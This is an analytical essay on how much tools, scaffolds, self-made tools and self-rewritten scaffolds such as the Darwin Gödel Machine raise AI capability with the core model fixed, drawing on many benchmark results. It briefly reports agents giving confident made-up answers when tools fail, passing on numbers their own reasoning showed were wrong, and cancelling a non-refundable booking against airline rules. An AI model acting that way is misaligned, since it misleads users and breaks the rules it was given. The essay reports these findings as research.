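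| An agent scaffold called LATS | more than 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |

Only the last of these leaves the core strictly unchanged. It is also by far the most expensive to run, because the model assigns subtasks to copies of itself and learns from failed attempts. Skipping extra training moves the cost from building the system to using it, which matters a great deal to a company that serves millions of users but hardly at all to someone who needs one important answer.

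Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They have little confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates are informative taken together. They also stress that a gain of 5 on one test doesn't make an enhancement as useful as five times the training, because training improves performance on many tasks at once and a calculator doesn't. The measure also breaks down when no amount of training would be enough. A search engine's compute-equivalent gain on questions about this morning's news, for example, would be infinite.

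The study is now three years old and covers models far weaker than today's. Its calculation is hard to repeat for current models because the leading developers rarely publish exact figures for training compute. A rough substitute is to estimate how long newer cores without tools take to match an older core with them. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic (2026) described in a system card of April 7, scored 56.8% on HLE without tools and 64.7% with them. By September 1, Fable 5.1 had reached 60.9% without tools, which closed about half of the gap. At that pace, cores would need about nine months to make up for the tools. On Chartography, the score without tools rose by 6 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September. Tools gave Fable 5 almost 48 points, and cores would need nearly two years to gain that much at the same rate. Progress in AI is too uneven for these estimates to be forecasts,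 but they give an idea of the size of the gains from tools.

### A better core compared with better tools

A better core can sometimes outweigh the tools. On HLE, OpenAI reports 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra with tools, slightly less than the 59.0% Anthropic reports for Mythos 5 without any. The two companies ran the exam separately, and OpenAI reports its model's best result at any level of reasoning effort, so a gap of 1.8 points means little. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra scored 97.6% and Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, so the HLE result doesn't show that Astra has the weaker core in general.

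ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can locate a particular button or menu item on a detailed screenshot, where the target typically fills less than a thousandth of the image. Mythos 5 found 87.3% of the targets without tools and 90.7% when it could crop the image and run code. Astra, a newer model, found 92.7% without tools, more than Mythos 5 found with them.

On Chartography, by contrast, adding an image-cropping tool helps much more than upgrading the core model. Opus 5 with tools scored 83.0%, almost twice what the stronger Fable 5.1 scored without them.

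New cores have brought very large gains where every model already has tools. On AutomationBench, Fable 5 completed 17% of the tasks, Fable 5.1 31.4%, and Fable 5.2 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks done on a computer's command line, Anthropic measured 24.7% for Fable 5 and 52.6% for Fable 5.1 in the same scaffold. An AI that kept Fable 5's core would have stayed at 24.7% with the same tools, unless it found or built better ones.

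### Different scaffolds around one model

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can explore unfamiliar interactive environments and work out what to do in them. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 99.9% for the model and 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scores come from different scaffolds. The official scaffold discards the model's reasoning after each action, so the model has to work out again at every step what it was doing. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol's score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the model's reasoning from step to step and the other to summarise old material instead of cutting it off.

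| Model | Scaffold | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | official | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | official | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's | 99.9% |

OpenAI also ran Astra in its own scaffold with two settings changed. If they are the same two it changed for Sol, about a third of the apparent 92-point jump from Sol to Astra comes from the scaffold and the rest from the new core. This assumes that the scaffold would help Astra as much as it helped Sol, which only a test of Astra in the official scaffold could confirm.

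Much of the fivefold increase from two settings may come from removing a handicap, so it supports the weak claim less strongly than it appears to. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also do badly in an unfamiliar game, and nobody would call ordinary memory an enhancement. The organisers imposed the restriction to measure the model without external help. Opus 5 reached 30.2% under the same restriction, nearly four times Sol's score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the ARC Prize team, which runs the test, attributes this to better logical reasoning. In unfamiliar environments, Opus 5 translated tasks into algebraic notation, which no AI model had done before in this test.

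Changing the scaffold usually matters less when the original one already keeps what the model needs. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line coding, Anthropic measured 83% for GPT-5.5 in a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. The test's maintainers got 81% with the same model and scaffold. Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, gave 83.4%, which is closer to Anthropic's result than the maintainers' score is.

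Several copies of one model can also work together. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds information that is hard to find on the web. A single copy of Mythos 5 answered 88.0% of the questions correctly. When a lead copy could start others and give them instructions, the score rose to 93.3%, with 44% fewer errors. On ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, a team of five copies scored 7.9 points higher than a single copy and passed 60% of the tests in less than a third of the time.

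These teams used more tokens in total, so their results partly show that a fixed model can become more accurate when more money is spent running it. The teams helped most on hard questions. On BrowseComp questions that earlier Claude models usually got right, a team of ten was typically slower than a single copy, because coordination took up the time saved by working in parallel. On questions that earlier models usually got wrong, the team was typically 1.6 times as fast as a single copy.

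Much simpler software, such as a program that extracts text from documents, can help just as much. The OfficeQA Pro test consists of questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when it received the documents as extracted text. Fable 5, which has the same weights, scored 57.9% when Databricks, which made the test, gave it images of the pages instead. Other differences between the two set-ups may have contributed to the gap, but Anthropic notes that scores fall substantially for all models when they have to work from the original files.

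### Whether the gains shrink as cores improve

On HLE, the gain from tools shrank with newer Claude models, as would be expected if a better core can do for itself what an older one needed a tool for. Tools added about 8 points for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, 5.5 for Mythos 5 and 4.1 for Fable 5.1. This is partly because a model with a higher score has fewer errors left to fix, but the share of errors that tools removed also fell, from 16% for Opus 4.8 to 10% for Fable 5.1. The last three Claude models in the table all scored between 64% and 65% with tools. Search and code may not be much use on the remaining questions.

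The June system card allows a comparison across several visual tests, because Anthropic ran two successive models on each of them in both ways.

| Test | Mythos Preview, without → with tools | Mythos 5, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQAPro (charts from many sources) | 71.2 → 73.6 (+2.4) | 71.6 → 72.9 (+1.3) |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts in research papers) | 86.2 → 92.5 (+6.3) | 88.9 → 93.5 (+4.6) |
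| LAB-Bench FigQA (figures in biology papers) | 82.4 → 89.3 (+6.9) | 88.9 → 90.7 (+1.8) |
| ChartMuseum (charts that need visual reasoning) | 80.7 → 92.2 (+11.5) | 85.9 → 93.2 (+7.3) |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (locating items on a screen) | 79.3 → 93.0 (+13.7) | 87.3 → 90.7 (+3.4) |
| BenchCAD (building a part from pictures) | 35.6 → 61.0 (+25.4) | 37.9 → 65.0 (+27.1) |

The gain shrank on five of the six tests. On ScreenSpot-Pro, it shrank partly because Mythos 5 received the screenshots at a higher resolution than Mythos Preview did, so it had less need to crop and enlarge them. The tool had been making up for a limit on what the older model could see.

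On BenchCAD, the gain grew slightly instead. Later models gained even more, with 40.6 points for Fable 5.1 and 45.5 for Opus 5. The tools do a different job in this test, which is to show the model what its program has built. The model still has to notice what is wrong with the shape and work out how to fix the code, so a model that is better at this gains more from each attempt.

A model's score without tools does not show how well it uses feedback from them. In the September tests, Fable 5 and Opus 5 were almost level on BenchCAD without tools, at 37.6% and 36.6%. With the same tools, Fable 5 reached 67.5% and Opus 5 reached 82.1%. How much a fixed-core AI could gain in the future would therefore depend heavily on how well its core used feedback when its design was frozen.

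Shrinking gains on existing tests also don't mean that tools are becoming less useful overall. Once models score above 90% on a test, with or without tools, developers move on to harder tests, where the gains can be large again. On Chartography, for example, tools doubled the score of even Fable 5.1, which gained the least of the three Claude models Anthropic tested on it.

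## The work that stays with the core

On BenchCAD, two Claude models that scored about the same without tools ended up almost 15 points apart with the same tools. A tool only does the piece of work that the core sends it, so the core still has to:

- notice that a tool applies
- put the problem into the tool's terms
- choose among the available tools
- judge whether the output is right
- fit the output into the larger task.

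### Noticing that a tool applies

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tested whether four small models call a calculator when they need one. They gave each model 4,000 arithmetic problems without a calculator, ten times each. They counted a model as needing the calculator for any problem it got wrong at least once. Then they made the calculator available. Llama-3.2-3B needed it for 2,085 problems but did not call it for 1,559 of them. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for only 578 problems and usually called it for those, but also called it for 1,526 problems it had always solved alone.

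A simple classifier could often detect from a model's internal activity that the model needed the calculator, even when the model did not call it. Cheng and colleagues trace most of the mismatches to the step between this signal and the call. A scaffold that could read the signal might therefore prompt the model to use the tool, without changing the weights.

Larger models also misjudge when to use tools. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on school-level word problems. The models averaged 0.53 tool calls on problems they usually solved alone and 0.58 on problems they usually failed, so their tool use hardly depended on whether they could solve a problem without help. With tools, their accuracy fell from 93% to 86% on the easy problems and rose from 16% to 46% on the hard ones. Chance probably exaggerates both changes,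 because Zeng and colleagues sorted the problems by the models' unaided scores. A problem that a model solved by luck counts as easy, and the model is then likely to do worse on it the next time.

### Putting the problem into the tool's terms

The most serious failure occurs when the core gives a tool the wrong problem and gets back a correct answer to it. Suppose someone drives 60 miles at 30 miles per hour, returns at 60, and asks for their average speed. The core sends (30 + 60) / 2 to the calculator, which returns 45. The arithmetic is right, but the trip covered 120 miles in three hours, so the average was 40. A better calculator would also return 45, and nothing in its output would reveal the core's mistake.

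The same thing happens with proof checkers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), by a team from Google DeepMind and several universities, describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean. Contributors have fixed 291 statements that did not express the intended problem. In 48% of these cases, the formal version misrepresented the original, for example by leaving out a condition. In another 35%, the writer overlooked how Lean treats a type or an operation. When Lean subtracts 5 from 3 in the natural numbers, for instance, it gets 0.

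One faulty definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives every polynomial infinitely many coefficients. Those beyond the highest power are zero, which is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. Any claim about all such polynomials was therefore trivially true, and Lean would have accepted a proof of it.

This difficulty is not unique to AI, since human experts wrote the early statements by hand. Many of the errors are also harmless. An audit of 100 statements found 14 that did not match their source, but only three of those made the claim weaker than intended. When a statement becomes too easy, a test may not reveal the error, because a model gets full credit for proving an oversimplified version of a problem, as *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) points out.

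The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how people can guard against this. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, and that it runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. No human could check that much code. But the Lean community also confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, which is short enough to read, according to News Maven's *17 million lines of code to solve a 167-year-old enigma* (2026). Most problems outside mathematics have no agreed statement to compare with.

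In everyday software, a tool may carry out a wrong request without flagging it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines AI agents that handle airline bookings. The agent is supposed to follow the airline's rules, which are in a document, but the booking tool accepts any properly formatted request. An agent can therefore cancel a non-refundable reservation, and the tool will report success. In 78% of the failures observed, the database ended up wrong and no tool raised an error.

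### Choosing among tools

Many systems connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) explains that the model sees each tool's name, description and input format, but never how it works. If two tools do similar jobs, the model can only tell them apart by how their makers describe them.

Finding and choosing the right tool becomes harder as the collection grows. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy. Near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, pushed the right tool out of the search results or confused the model when they appeared beside it. A fixed-core AI that keeps adding tools therefore needs to describe them well and remove near-duplicates.

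If the right tool is missing, a model may use an unsuitable one instead. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash stated that there was no sign of a posted payment schedule. The tool it had used returned only data about exemptions, so it could not have shown a schedule even if one had been posted.

### Judging the output

Tools sometimes return wrong results, and the core has to decide whether to rely on them. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered what three tools returned to 14 models. When web search results contained a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, the models repeated it 68.0% of the time. They repeated 40.1% of the false claims in summaries from another AI, and 35.5% of the wrong numbers from a program that did arithmetic.

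It is often reasonable for a model to believe a search engine about who is chancellor, since the search engine's information may be newer. But models also gave up answers they already knew. All 14 models could say without tools that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results. When the arithmetic program gave a wrong number, models adopted it on 33.5% of the problems they had solved correctly without the program.

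Some models noticed the problem and passed on the wrong number anyway. Two Qwen models had fully visible reasoning, which contained the correct number in 64% and 73% of such cases. Six of the models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers that came from their own tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers. The two conditions differed in other ways too, but the models clearly could reject these numbers. Instructing the models to verify suspicious results with further tool calls lowered the adoption rate for tool-supplied numbers from 40.2% to 30.4%.

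Models handle failures better when the tool reports them. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents recognised a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message and in 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where none existed, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that happened to be right. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident, made-up answer.

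Even a proof checker can be wrong. In July 2026, the verification expert Ramana Kumar posted an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that repeating a simple rule eventually takes every positive whole number to 1. The proof checker Lean accepted it. According to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kumar reviewed the argument and found that the same method could make Lean accept a plain falsehood. The release note from Lean (2026) confirms that a bug in the kernel, which checks the proofs, allowed a "proof" of any theorem. The bug was found only because a person was suspicious, and the developers fixed it the day they received the report.

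### Fitting the output into the larger task

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks in simulated companies, with 91 tools for handling files, running code and using accounting software. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria. The researchers examined 74 failures by the top three models. None came from misusing a tool, and between 59% and 79%, depending on the model, were failures of reasoning.

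In one case, Fable 5 treated a report by a programme director as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. In another, Muse Spark 1.1 worked out the correct allocation, then spoiled it by adjusting the weights again. An AI judge sorted the failures into categories, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But a more elaborate scaffold that could delegate subtasks to other agents raised scores by only 1.2 points on average, which also suggests that the difficulty lay mostly in the cores.

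A core can also ignore a correct result it already has. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested agents that could look up facts from earlier sessions. In the hardest tasks, one of these agents retrieved the correct, up-to-date value in 55 episodes but acted on it in only 30 of them.

### How the remaining work limits the speed-up

The work that stays with the core also limits how much time tools can save. Sotala discusses Amdahl's law, which describes this limit for computers with many processors, and the same reasoning applies to tools.

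Suppose the core alone would take one unit of time to do a task. It spends a share p of that time on work that a tool could do s times as fast, and the remaining 1 − p on work that only the core can do. With the tool, the first part takes p/s and the second still takes 1 − p. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, so the whole task speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If p is 0.6 and s is 1,000, the task takes 0.4 + 0.0006 = 0.4006 units, which makes it about 2.5 times as fast. If p is 0.95, it takes 0.05095 units and is about 19.6 times as fast.

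| Share handed over (p) | Tool 10 times as fast | Tool 1,000 times as fast | Instant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91.0 | 100 |

When a tool takes over 60% of the work, making it a hundred times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 2.2 to 2.5. Raising the share to 95% with the faster tool multiplies the speed-up by almost eight. Once a tool is fairly fast, the share of the work it can take over therefore matters much more than its speed. Speed matters more when the share is close to 100%, as the bottom row shows.

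The formula leaves out the time the core spends writing requests and checking results. If this takes a share h of the original time, the new total is (1 − p) + h + p/s. With p at 0.95, s at 1,000 and h at 0.05, the speed-up falls from 19.6 to 9.9. More careful checking would catch more of the errors described above, but it would also use some of the time the tools save.

Amdahl's law can mislead because it assumes that the task stays the same. Sotala mentions the computer scientist John Gustafson's reply that people with more computing power often use it to solve a larger problem in the same time. Suppose an analyst spends 40 minutes choosing assumptions and 60 minutes calculating. With a calculator 1,000 times as fast, the analyst could finish in just over 40 minutes, or could spend the full 100 minutes and test 1,000 times as many cases. The second option yields about 600 times as much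 work, although the extra cases may be worth far less than 600 times as much.

The law also does not apply to work the core could never do alone, such as answering questions about this morning's news, because there is no original time to divide into shares. Tools can raise the chance of success as well as the speed. On 100 Lean problems in *Formal Conjectures*, Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% in a single attempt without tools and 68.0% when it could use Lean's tools over several turns.

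### Chess, proofs and perception

A language model that sends every position to a strong chess engine plays far above its own level. The core only has to copy the position into the engine's notation and copy the move back. The engine may report a score and the predicted next moves, but it doesn't explain its choice in terms a learner could use. If someone asks why a move is good, the core has to rely on its own weaker understanding of chess, and its explanation may sound convincing and be wrong.

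The engine's skill doesn't transfer either. In a variant where the aim is to lose all one's pieces, the engine would still find excellent moves for ordinary chess. The core would have to notice that these moves didn't suit the variant, and then play at its own level without the engine's help. These limits matter a great deal to someone who wants a teacher, though not to someone who only wants to win ordinary games.

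In mathematics, a core can add to what a specialised AI achieves alone. On the same 100 Lean problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 22.2% alone, and AlphaProof, a much narrower system that searches for formal proofs, proved 48.7%. AlphaProof Nexus, which has Gemini sketch a proof and can pass the subgoals to AlphaProof, proved 66.0%. Feedback from Lean and repeated attempts account for some of that gain. Opus 5, using Lean's tools without AlphaProof, did slightly better than Nexus.

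Perception is harder to hand over, because the core may not notice that it has misread an image. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind test of 544 questions that most people find easy, found that 73% of wrong answers across 18 models were in visual perception. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly in single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and four variants of each question. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

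The 73% partly reflects the choice of questions, since the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also finds consistent weaknesses. Neither result shows that tools can't help. *Humanity's First Exam* deliberately gave the models no tools, and cropping images helped a great deal on Chartography.

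### The share can grow

Better tools can raise p itself. A specialised vision model could count the mugs, and a forecasting model could predict next month's sales. If such tools reduced the core's share of the work from 5% to 1%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 20 to 100. The share of work that a fixed-core AI can hand over today is therefore a poor guide to the share it could hand over in ten years.

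Software can even take over part of the judging. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a scaffold that tests each result against conditions any correct answer must meet. If someone asks for hotels under $100 and the tool returns one at $140, the software can detect the error without using the model. When the scaffold withheld results that failed the test, only 1.7% of answers were wrong. But it achieved this by declining to answer, so somebody still had to find the right answer. The scaffold also can't check a condition that nobody has written down.

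Some of the remaining work is easy to overlook because people do it without noticing, as Yudkowsky has argued about the mental work of using tools. A vision model can count the mugs that aren't steaming, but something has to decide that their number matters. A narrow AI could make that decision in a familiar setting, such as a factory that inspects the same product every day. In an unfamiliar setting, it would need much of the general judgement that defines a core.

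### When the core hands over everything

In the extreme case, a weak AI forwards every request to a stronger one and copies back the reply. The stronger AI chooses the method, calls any other tools and checks the result. The pair is then almost exactly as capable as the stronger AI, and the gain to the weaker one could be enormous.

To decide whose capability this is, we could replace the weaker core with a short program that forwards messages. If the results stay the same, the core contributed nothing. The model with the chess engine would fail this test in ordinary games, where it only copies the engine's moves. Gemini would probably pass it in AlphaProof Nexus, where something has to sketch the proof and break it into subgoals. By this standard, the weak AI has access to the stronger one's capability but adds none of its own.

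A core that can't evaluate the reports it receives is only as reliable as the AI that writes them. Current models sometimes come close to this when they delegate reading. When Yang and colleagues had an AI assistant read long documents and report on them, the main models adopted 94.7% of the false claims planted in the assistant's reports.

Delegating to a stronger AI therefore makes the weak claim true almost by definition, whether or not it counts as self-improvement. It also does not explain where the stronger AI came from. If someone built it by designing a better core, the gain came from the kind of redesign that the fixed-core case was supposed to exclude. To find out what tools can add without such redesign, we have to look at tools that are narrower than the core, or that the core could have made itself.

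## How an AI makes tools and rewrites its own scaffold

An AI that can write programs can make its own tools. Most of its scaffold is also software, so it can rewrite much of that without changing its core. How much it gains depends largely on how often it reuses its programs and whether it can tell which ones work.

### From a script to a tool

Suppose an AI has to enter a supplier's invoices into a company's accounts, and its tools read the supplier's file format badly. To make a tool for the job, it would have to:

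1. notice that the format is causing the trouble and will come up again
2. write a program that extracts the date, the amount and so on
3. run the program on a few invoices it has already read correctly, and fix any errors
4. describe what the program does and when to use it
5. save the program and its description somewhere that outlasts the current task
6. find the description when the next such invoice arrives, and run the program.

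*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers on such libraries, adds maintenance to the list because stored programs become outdated as formats, software and models change. The field is very young, with 103 of the 124 papers dating from the first five months of 2026.

Making a tool takes more work than doing the job once, so it is worthwhile only if the AI uses the tool many times. If making the tool takes M tokens, and one job takes w tokens without it and u with it, the tool breaks even after M / (w − u) uses. Suppose an AI uses 60,000 tokens to write a program that cuts the tokens needed to read a supplier's invoice from 6,000 to 1,000. The program breaks even after 12 invoices. After 100 invoices, the AI has used 160,000 tokens instead of 600,000. But if the supplier closes after three invoices, it has used 63,000 instead of 18,000. Which tools will be needed again often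 can't be predicted. If only one in four such tools turns out to be useful, it takes 48 uses of that one to save the tokens used to make all four.

Two systems from 2023 introduced the main ideas. Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft, saved each working program in a library and looked it up by its description when a similar task arose. In LATM ("large language models as tool makers"), an expensive model wrote and tested a Python tool once, and a cheaper model then used it on every problem of the same kind. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) points out that all the problems in a LATM task needed the same tool, so the cheaper model never had to choose one.

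Later studies found very little reuse in some libraries. LEGO-Prover stores lemmas (small proved statements) for use in later mathematical proofs. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) found that the system rarely reused a lemma and never reused one twice. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) found no sign that the stored lemmas helped even as examples to imitate. The lemmas seem to have been too specific to the problems they came from. *Beyond Static Tools* reports a similar pattern in scientific work, where earlier systems used most of their tools only once or twice. When a newer system split its tools into basic operations such as unit conversions, it used many of them 10 to 50 times or more. In the invoice example, that increase in reuse would be roughly the difference between losing and saving tokens.

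### Making tools during the job

In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the first three steps without storage. Their agent makes tools while it repairs a piece of software but doesn't keep them for the next repair.

The agent builds on mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code whose only tool is a command line. The model's weights are unchanged, but the text it receives differs in two ways. The opening instructions now include examples of how to write a tool as a script, and say that a tool can serve any purpose and need not be general. After every command, the scaffold also prompts the model to review its steps and decide whether a new tool would help.

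One of the resulting tools replaces text in a file and warns if the text isn't there. The standard command for this, sed, reports success even when it has changed nothing, so a model that uses it may proceed as if it had fixed the bug. Another tool, which nobody would have thought to supply in advance, displays files in MARC, a library catalogue format. The model needed it to diagnose one particular bug.

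The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Core | Without tool-making | With tool-making | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

All four models solved between 16 and 24 more problems out of 500. These gains are worth having at such a low cost, but they are smaller than some of the differences between cores. GPT-5 with tools it had made still did worse than Claude 4.5 Sonnet without tool-making. The scores without tool-making come from earlier published runs, so small differences in set-up may have contributed to the gains.

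On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with 731 problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 45.8% with tools it made itself and 43.6% in SWE-agent, a scaffold of nearly 7,000 lines with editing and viewing tools that people designed. At least in programming, a good core can therefore make tools for itself that are about as useful as those experts make.

Xia and colleagues also tested variants on 50 randomly chosen problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% without tool-making, 64% with only the opening instructions, and 76% when the scaffold also asked it to reflect after each step. Asking it to reflect only raised the number of tools from 2.9 to 3.3 per problem, so it may have led the model to make more suitable ones. However, each problem counts for two points in a sample this small, and the 14-point gain is almost three times the gain on the full test.

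Weaker cores can do worse when they make their own tools. On the same 50 problems, GPT-5-Nano's score fell from 44% to 14%. It didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. GPT-5-Mini lost two points on this subset but gained about three on the full test, so it probably benefits slightly. An AI with a core fixed at GPT-5-Nano's level would do better with tools that someone else had made.

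### Whether stored tools help

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, tested the remaining steps with stronger models. The models did simulated office work from TheAgentCompany, which is set in a software company, and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law. In one condition, they had a catalogue of ready-made tools, such as functions for sending messages and editing files. In another, they had only a command line, where they could write and run any program. In a third, they had the command line and a folder that lasted from task to task, which they were encouraged to fill with reusable tools.

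| Available tools | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 / GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 / GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made catalogue | 44.9% / 45.3% | 41.1% / 39.8% |
| Command line | 69.4% / 67.1% | 48.5% / 44.6% |
| Command line and own library | 67.1% / 66.4% | 46.9% / 45.9% |

Both models did much better with the command line than with the catalogue, but adding a library of their own tools made no detectable difference. Of the 75 tools they made, they reused 42 in later tasks. But GPT-5.5's calls to stored tools succeeded less often than its freshly written commands, and Opus 4.8's succeeded about equally often.

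The break-even formula may explain this. A model that can write a short script whenever it needs one spends little effort w without the stored tool, perhaps hardly more than the effort u of finding and running it. If w − u is close to zero, no realistic number of uses will make up for the effort of making the tool. Storing a tool should help mainly when it is hard to make or contains knowledge that the core would have trouble working out again.

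Many developers now store such knowledge as *skills*. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, which the model opens when the skill's description seems relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and scaffold. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. But when three of the combinations had to write their own skills before starting, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Some of the skills contained errors stated confidently. In other cases, the model never opened the skills it had written, or writing them took effort away from the task.

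*Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) found a milder version of this in finance. On a scale from 0 to 1, skills written by people raised the average score by 0.162, while skills the AI wrote for itself raised it by a negligible 0.005. The human-written skills helped most in building investment portfolios (0.278), where they included tested programs for the calculations, and much less in analysing companies (0.054).

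Testing makes a large difference. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Luna developed a skill for each of 83 SkillsBench tasks. The model tries out a skill, reads the record of what went wrong and writes one or two revised versions at a time, up to four in total per skill. It then runs the revised versions, and a separate copy of the model rejects any that make no real change or that the model never opens.

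| Skills available to GPT-6 Luna | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written, untested | 42.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Self-written, tested and revised | 60.7% |

With its core unchanged, the model went from doing slightly worse with its own skills than with none to doing better with them than with human-made ones. People still wrote better skills for cybersecurity and finance, but the model's own were much better on the five mathematics tasks. Developing one skill took about 8.8 million tokens on average, so a skill that saves a few thousand tokens per use would have to be used more than a thousand times to save as many as it took to develop. The stronger reason to make a skill is that it lets the model do tasks it would otherwise fail.

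The model also revised its instructions for developing skills, which are themselves a skill. It reached 60.7% with the revised instructions, compared with 55.9% with the original ones. The revision cost about as much as developing eleven skills, which added about 13% to the cost of each of the 83 skills.

### Rewriting the scaffold

An AI can also change the software that controls when it uses its tools, what it remembers and how it checks its work. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such changes as typically faster and easier to undo than changes to a model's weights.

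*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known system of this kind. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change instead. It starts with one agent, made up of a fixed model, a command line and a simple editing tool, and keeps an archive of every working agent it produces. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The parent studies the logs of its test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.

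The new agent then tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it enters the archive and tries 50 more. The most promising agents go on to try 200 tasks in total. An agent can stay in the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, which proved useful because two of the steps that led to the final best agent had lowered the score.

The success rate on part of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50% after 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best agent could view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and could make several attempts at a problem and have a model pick the best one. Zhang and colleagues say one run takes about two weeks, and Xia and colleagues say it costs around $22,000.

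In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) improved the information on which each change is based. DGM bases a change on a single failed attempt. Their system, MGM, can also compare an agent's attempts at different tasks, which helps to tell a lasting weakness from an accident, or compare two agents' attempts at the same task, so that one can adopt what worked for the other. They tested MGM against the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), an earlier successor to DGM that chooses parents by how well their descendants do. Both used the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and each had a budget of 24 rewrites and 200 test attempts.

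| Test (60 tasks each) | Starting scaffold | After HGM | After MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

This small model scored higher on Polyglot than GPT-5's published result, so a good scaffold can make up for a much weaker core model on some tasks. The MGM runs took 96 and 40 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or about 770 and 320 chip-hours.

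### Whether the gains carry over

If a rewritten scaffold helped only with the model and test it was developed on, the AI would have to start again for every new kind of work. Both groups therefore tried their scaffolds on other models or tests without changing them further.

| Scaffold developed on | Then used for | Starting scaffold | Rewritten scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, by DGM | the same test, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
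| SWE-bench, by DGM | the same test, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
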